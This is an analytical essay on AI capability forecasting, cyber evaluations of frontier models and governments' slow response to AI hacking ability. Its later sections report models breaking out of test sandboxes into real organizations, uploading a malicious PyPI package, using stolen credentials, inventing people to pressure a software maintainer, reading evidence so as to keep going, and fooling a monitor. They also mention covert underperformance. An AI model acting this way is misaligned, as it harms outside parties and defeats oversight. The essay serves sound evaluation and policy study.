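A model's time horizon describes task difficulty, though people often take it to mean how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take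 a new hire two hours. An experienced employee might do it much faster.

### How a doubling time becomes a forecast

If the horizon doubles every d days, a model released t days from now should have a horizon of:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is today's horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 320 minutes (5.3 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The doubling time was 196 days when METR started the trend in 2019, 131 days when it started in 2023, and 89 days when it started in 2024.

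| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Wait for a 160-hour horizon (four working weeks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 19 hours | 71 hours | 32 months |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours | 21 months |
| 89 days | 92 hours | 1,571 hours | 14 months |

After two years, the longest forecast is 22 times the shortest, although all three come from the same measurements.

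Much smaller errors in the doubling time also matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of four months and the true figure is 10% shorter, at 3.6 months, the forecast for two years ahead will be far too low. The forecaster would expect six doublings, which multiply the horizon by 64, but there would be 6.7, which multiply it by 102, almost 60% more.

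An error in the starting point doesn't compound over time. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the top of METR's range, 2.3 times METR's estimate, every later forecast is too low by the same factor. With a four-month doubling time, the forecast is always about five months behind.

The last column of the table suggests that an organization can use such a trend more reliably to estimate when models will be able to do a month's work than to estimate how much they will be able to do in two years. A 10% error in the doubling time changes the wait for any given horizon by only about 10%, and the wait is usually what a planner needs to know.

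### The 2026 forecasts so far

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

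Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months implies a doubling time of seven months, which was the average since 2019. The faster rate since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours, so the experts may have been extending the older trend. But the median expert didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, and even a seven-month doubling time would reach it in 2027, so they must have expected progress to slow down.

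Good forecasters who knew the data made the same kind of mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

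Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly 40 hours, at the top of Cotra's January range and close to the 37 hours that a 131-day doubling time gives. The comparison is loose because the tasks are new, but Cotra's March correction may turn out to be further off than the original forecast.

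AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

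In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and their six-month predictions mostly came true within six to 18 months. This complicates the case for discounting what OpenAI told Microsoft in 2017 because OpenAI was asking for money. But Todd's evidence comes from 18 months of unusually fast progress, and treating Sutskever's predictions about robots as only slightly too optimistic would have produced bad forecasts.

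The panel's latest published survey of risks closed on June 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them. The forecast wasn't wrong, but a company that took it as a promise of several years without government restrictions would have been unprepared for the suspension.

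### When extending the trend goes wrong

Extrapolating trends did better than most expert judgment in these comparisons, mainly because the experts kept expecting a slowdown that didn't come. Todd admits he put several forecasts halfway between the fast recent trend and the slower old one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away.

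Forecasters have also expected too much. In early 2025 there were plausible arguments that reinforcement learning would produce a sudden jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. ryan_greenblatt had found them reasonably compelling, but acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the jump hadn't come. The scenario "AI 2027" also predicted faster progress than occurred. Its creators reported in a July 2026 update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 75% of the predicted pace. People who overestimated progress had mostly predicted that a trend would accelerate, while those who underestimated it had predicted that the trend would flatten.

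The trend itself can mislead, partly because doubling the time a task takes a person does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Models could therefore cross that range quickly without improving much, which would make progress since 2023 look faster than it was. This can't fully explain the speedup, because horizons kept growing quickly afterward, from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 with Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days.

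A trend can also be accurate for the test but misleading about the work people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have released on their staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

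METR's November update supports the same conclusion. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer. Their failure at designing tests is therefore little comfort to anyone worried about hacking, since a program can usually confirm whether a break-in has worked.

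Finally, the conditions behind a trend can change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now does much of the research. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate is right, even the most recent doubling time may soon be out of date.

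### Whether anyone used the forecasts

No published study seems to trace any of these forecasts to a decision inside an AI company or a government. We can at least work out what the forecasts would have justified.

Many mistaken forecasts were still good enough to act on. The median Cybench forecast was that the score would rise from 35% to 62% within a year, which was reason enough to start strengthening networks. Even some low probabilities justified action, because preparing for an event is worthwhile when its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the benefit if the event happens (p > C/B). A superforecaster who gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance should therefore have paid for preparations worth more than about 43 times their cost if it happened, and an expert who gave it 8.6% should have paid for those worth more than about 12 times their cost. The better forecast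 would have changed the decision only for preparations worth between 12 and 43 times their cost.

A better forecast might have made more of a difference at Google, where the decision depended on the chance of a rival launching first. In the example with a development cost of 50, raising that estimate from 20% to 50% would have changed the answer. But no forecast would have helped Nokia's middle managers speak up, or made any division of Microsoft willing to pay for OpenAI's computing.

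Forecasts are also becoming cheap. Hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Early in 2026, the expert panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test, by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) stresses that many of the superforecasters thought the test's design favored AI. By July, AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

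Alexander's first open question is whether AI can make *conditional* forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. Microsoft's executives needed that kind of forecast in 2017 to judge how much they would gain by funding OpenAI, because a general prediction about AI would not have been enough.

METR itself provides the clearest example of using a trend in a real assessment. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a new Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to find the limit of its abilities. METR therefore compared the results with the trend, judged that they roughly fitted it, and concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 that September, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic,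 including scores on 212 benchmarks.

This was a reasonable way to fill a gap, and METR had also seen Mythos 5 make poor choices on an open-ended research task. But evaluators test a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend, and the same 38 tasks could also have been too easy to measure a model far ahead of it.

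## How tests for dangerous capabilities fall behind

METR's hardest tasks, which measured general skill at software work, became too easy for Mythos 5. Tests for *dangerous capabilities*, abilities of an AI system that could cause severe harm, have the same problem and several others. Most of the public evidence is about hacking, where success is easy to check and models have improved very quickly.

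### From a feared harm to a score

An evaluation starts with a *threat model*, a specific account of who might use AI to do what harm. For example, a criminal with little training might use a model to take over a company's network. Evaluators can't attack a real company, so they write tasks that stand in for parts of the attack. In a *capture-the-flag* task, the model has to find a weakness in a target computer and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A *cyber range* is a whole simulated network, where the model has to combine many such steps. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, moved from public capture-the-flag tasks to its own ranges because the public tasks were too simple and unrealistic.

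The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators give the model tools and a token budget, and they often switch off the safeguards that would block an attack. They run each task several times, then compare the score with a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

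A test can show that a model has a capability more easily than it can rule one out, because a model that fails might succeed under other conditions or on another attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten in a row 35% of the time, but an attacker who makes 30 attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model's hacking ability is too weak to pose an unacceptable risk. The strength of that argument depends on which threats and tasks the developer chooses and how well the testers elicit the model's abilities.

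### The UK's simulated networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten (results quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

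AISI and the security company SpecterOps took five months to build Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a way in on its earlier ranges but not on this one. It published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Reported | Model | Network | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
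| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April or May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

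Small differences in this table mean little. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per run, their totals over ten runs each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Luck can't explain the Zero Energy results, because even allowing for chance, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74%.

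*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test on a simulated company with separate Windows account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for any of the company's Windows systems. AISI told it to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password on the research network, and gave it no other guidance. The models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

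GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, also by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### What the simulated company lacked

AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. AISI also had to disable a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines found in real companies. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but old machines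 and careless users would have given the models more ways in.

The range also had a setup error. Its router let models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test therefore doesn't show that the models could have broken into those computers. They still had to defeat the hardened systems behind them, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, even though it could presumably exploit the same error.

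Three months earlier, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, had been more reassuring. It reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, since a network with nobody defending it is arguably not fully hardened. But a security manager who took Irregular's conclusion as a reason to wait would have had to reconsider by December.

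### Tests that stop the model too soon

Tests can underestimate a model by ending too early. AISI allowed each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. In a paper earlier in 2026, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps models completed by up to 59%. An attacker with enough money could run a model for longer without any special skill.

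A token limit can greatly lower a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, and the median run used 73.1 million tokens. In April, AISI had capped its harder capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. That cap would have ended at least half of these runs before they succeeded, lowering the score from 100% to 50% or less. At the price of these runs, 100 million tokens cost about $230, so few serious attackers would stop at 50 million to save money.

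Better software tools or human guidance could also have improved the results, according to Zorz's account of AISI's report. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Finally, a test may understate a model's ability because the model does worse work than it could, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### When every strong model passes

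A test can also be too easy to show how far apart two models are. Irregular and AISI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular: single tasks in attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: single tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: single tasks in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| AISI: Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

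A test made up of short tasks can make a much more capable model look only slightly better. METR's time-horizon formula helps explain why. Suppose one model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 10 hours, and another does so on tasks that take 100 hours. If k, which sets how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer, is 1 for both, the models score 91% and 99% on one-hour tasks, but 9% and 50% on 100-hour tasks.

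Evaluators call a test *saturated* when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is more capable. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra saturated ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, with a score of 100%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Part of that gap may be because the model had learned about the older flaws in training. The original test could therefore overstate a model's ability to exploit unfamiliar software while hiding any further improvement.

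AISI wrote in April that ranges without defenses would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the best models. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's tests by May. But AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and companies were releasing leading models faster than that. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

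Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes skeptics who argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. But these scores fit equally well with both companies having built dangerous models, and comparing the two models can't show which interpretation is right.

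### When the tests reached real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face (see *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* for the dates). Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion but did not know its source. Anthropic then began searching its own records and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the organizations told Anthropic they had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.

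The runs were capture-the-flag tasks in test environments that Irregular built. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It kept going after its written reasoning had identified the company as real.
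- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognized that the target was real.

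That search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Much less is public about Meta and Google. Meta confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague", and Fortune reported that Meta promised a full account after its investigation. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies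 in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026). Neither company's initial confirmation makes clear what it knew beforehand or how it noticed the hacking. But three competing developers had relied on Irregular to keep their tests sealed off, so similar mistakes in its work exposed all three.

AISI had an incident of its own, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed the behavior on July 28, three days after it began, because data was leaving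 through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

### What nobody had thought to test

Anthropic had some warning. Its published reports on earlier models had described milder forms of the same behavior. Mythos Preview, for example, had searched a computer's running programs for users' passwords and other credentials. Anthropic also had the transcripts of the incidents, in one case since January. But its tests before release did not show that anything this severe was likely. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within the exercise's limits.

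When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary testing, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. Even so, changing the situation made the behavior common, while running more of the old tests would not have helped much. The incidents occurred in about one run in 23,500, so another thousand ordinary runs would have had only about a 4% chance of producing one. Like Kasper's criteria for judging Canon's aligner, Anthropic's old tests didn't cover the part that mattered.

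Monitoring systems can fail too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

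Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, partly because Claude's reasoning described the internet as part of the simulation. For the September assessment, they edited the PyPI transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real and ran Mythos 5 again from that point. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence that the setting was real was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also concluded that the July report had made too strong a claim about what Claude believed.

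AISI's error was closer to NASA's with the O-rings. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Unlike NASA, it caught the problem before anyone was hurt and published an account a week later.

Anthropic had the evidence, and the precautions would have taken little effort. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand, or reading the logs more thoroughly, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. But the published accounts don't mention anyone who interpreted the evidence correctly before July. From what is known so far, Anthropic failed at the first step, noticing the problem, because nobody was checking the transcripts for it.

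### How much warning the tests gave

In these organizations' defense, they found the changes and told everyone. AISI announced in April that a model could take over a weakly defended network, warned that stronger models were coming, and urged organizations to invest in defense. Anthropic disclosed incidents that the known victims had missed. Readers of these reports had far better information than outsiders had about Google's chatbots in mid-2022, and had no reason to be surprised by the direction of progress.

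The speed was harder to foresee, even for AISI. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Forecasters had made a milder version of this mistake about Cybench. AISI's scoring may have contributed, because nobody can see a change coming from a score that goes from no successes to all successes in one generation of models. AISI's results on The Last Ones were more informative because it also counted steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack but averaged 16 of the 32 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview, so observers could see models getting closer before one completed it.

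The timing of the reports also reduced their value. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, met its Critical threshold. It began releasing the model on September 3 (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident of its own and was only starting to resume most of its testing around October 1 (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). So one of the best-equipped public testers could run only some of its tests when the model came out, and the Zero Energy results appeared 89 days after the release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, from November 10 to 13, but the results were not public until about two weeks after the launch.

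For most companies, the deadline that matters is when attackers can run a model this capable without safeguards. That could happen once an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download, catches up. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking. Later tests showed smaller gaps, though AISI cautions that this may not hold for the most recent jumps in capability. If the 2025 gap still applied, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would arrive between March and July 2027, three to seven months after the December report. That is enough time to install security updates and check who has administrator access, but probably too little for a large organization to redesign its network.

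## Why governments were late to react to AI hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of some of the largest US banks about the model. Officials in other countries followed within days. They responded quickly to the announcement, but tests had shown AI hacking ability growing for more than a year.

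### The official response in April and May

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) and a Sullivan & Cromwell legal memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), both date the Washington meeting to that Tuesday. Bessent and Powell arranged it at short notice, but many of the bank CEOs were already in town for an industry meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Anthropic says it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before the release, which probably explains how they could act the same day.

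Canada's central bank, finance department and big banks discussed Mythos that Friday, a Bank of Canada spokesperson told The Canadian Press (Karadeglija, 2026). In April, the country's banking regulator, OSFI, also emailed a warning to the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers, according to documents that Reuters obtained and GDN Online described.

The British government sent businesses an open letter on April 15. A week later, a group of banks and authorities convened by the Bank of England declared the industry "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). On the same day, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said organizations needed to act with "10 times urgency" (Manthorpe, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, 2026). On May 15, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial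 Conduct Authority jointly told companies to plan for models "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Two press accounts of that April's International Monetary Fund meetings in Washington show how suddenly Mythos became a concern, though they differ on how much it dominated the talks. *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, describes Mythos as the dominant subject, although few policymakers had expected to discuss it until about a week earlier. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that the Middle East war dominated and that Mythos added "a layer of dread". Most European regulators had not been able to test the model,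 and François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, called the authority's response "a process that is starting".

### What was public before April

A year earlier, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) had described a fictional company that trains a model called Agent-1 in late 2025. The training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web on its own also makes it "a good hacker". Hacking uses many of the same skills, because an attacker has to understand how a program works, find a mistake in it and write another program to exploit that mistake. Anthropic later gave nearly the same explanation for Mythos, saying that it had not trained the model to hack and that the ability "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

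*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, predicted that the best model would solve 80% of the Cybench hacking tasks by December 2025 and all of them by December 2026. The 2025 figure was within two points of the actual score, much closer than the median forecast in AI Digest's survey. The comparison is rough because Dean's forecast allowed ten attempts at each task and included unreleased models. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score by April 2026, eight months earlier than Dean predicted.

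A finance ministry could still reasonably have ignored the scenario, which was a story containing hundreds of predictions. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch had worked on its timelines, and even they found it "farfetched" at the time, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*. The scenario also has the company release Agent-1 to the public, whereas Anthropic held Mythos Preview back. But officials had more conventional sources:

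- In May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make break-ins more effective and shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and attacks on it. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.
- In October 2025 a G7 group of financial cyber experts issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity. The Bank of England and the US Treasury chair this group together.
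- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work in attempts to break into about 30 organizations.
- In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described an "extraordinary pace of development", based on tests of more than 30 AI systems.
- In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) recalled this figure when Mythos came out.

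In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized British financial authorities' "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). The Bank of England rejected the criticism in a letter dated April 1, six days before the Mythos announcement. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes the Bank's work on AI investment and on how AI agents might affect trading.

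The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the committee again in July and defended the Bank's speed. He wrote that it had focused on advanced AI and hacking "since the release of Anthropic's Mythos model" (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). That supports the committee's complaint, at least on hacking, although the Bank was already working by April 1 to include AI in its cyber tests.

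### Which agencies could have acted sooner

A fair test of officials' foresight is whether, by late 2025, they could have expected AI models to soon find and exploit software flaws faster than many organizations could fix them. The test shouldn't require them to have predicted the Mythos announcement itself, which nobody outside Anthropic could have done.

| Agencies | Was the evidence at hand? | Did someone read it correctly? | Was there an affordable response? |
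| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance ministries and central banks | Yes | Partly, but no public document shows an official pressing for action on hacking | Yes, an earlier warning to banks |
| Cyber agencies | Yes | Yes on the direction, less so on the speed | Yes, though they mostly advise and cannot compel |
| AI institutes | Yes, they produced much of it | Yes | Yes, publishing the latest estimates sooner |

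The finance ministries and central banks come closest to an avoidable miss, because they could have issued a warning with so little effort. The Canadian regulator's April bulletin, OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), told banks to install security updates faster, keep an inventory of their systems and limit how far an intruder could move. It tied this advice to guidelines from 2022 to 2024. Sullivan & Cromwell gave companies similar advice and noted that none of it was new. Regulators could have issued much the same bulletin in the fall of 2025. The evidence on the second part of the test is weaker, because the parliamentary committee was writing about AI in finance generally. HFW's *AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary, lists weak cybersecurity as one of several concerns about stability.

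The NCSC had noticed the trend and told people about it. Before the Mythos announcement, it and AISI had also written a guide to how defenders could use AI, which AISI announced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. But the NCSC struggled to get people to act. According to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, the government's April letter largely repeated advice that officials had given for years and companies had followed unevenly.

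The US had a different problem. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect everything from banks to power plants. Anthropic briefed CISA on Mythos, but two weeks after the announcement the agency still could not use the model, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The National Security Agency (NSA) already had access, and the Commerce Department's AI testing center reportedly did too. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders were complaining that the White House's cyber office had not adequately briefed them on using the model. By July 7, CISA was using Mythos to check government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

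CISA therefore failed at the last step, acting, though this may not have been its fault. Anthropic chose who got Mythos first. The Pentagon had also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. But that dispute can't be the whole explanation, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and used Mythos anyway.

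AISI had the best information. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, which means task length would grow 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. AISI published the February estimate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only after Mythos had exceeded both trends. It isn't public whether the Treasury or the Bank of England saw the figure in February, so it's unclear whether they missed the warning or saw it and didn't act.

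### Why warnings often fail to change policy

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts's study of military surprises, argues that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the analysis made the crucial mistakes most often, and the people who collected the information seldom did. The leaders were busy, the evidence was ambiguous, and they interpreted it in light of policies they already had.

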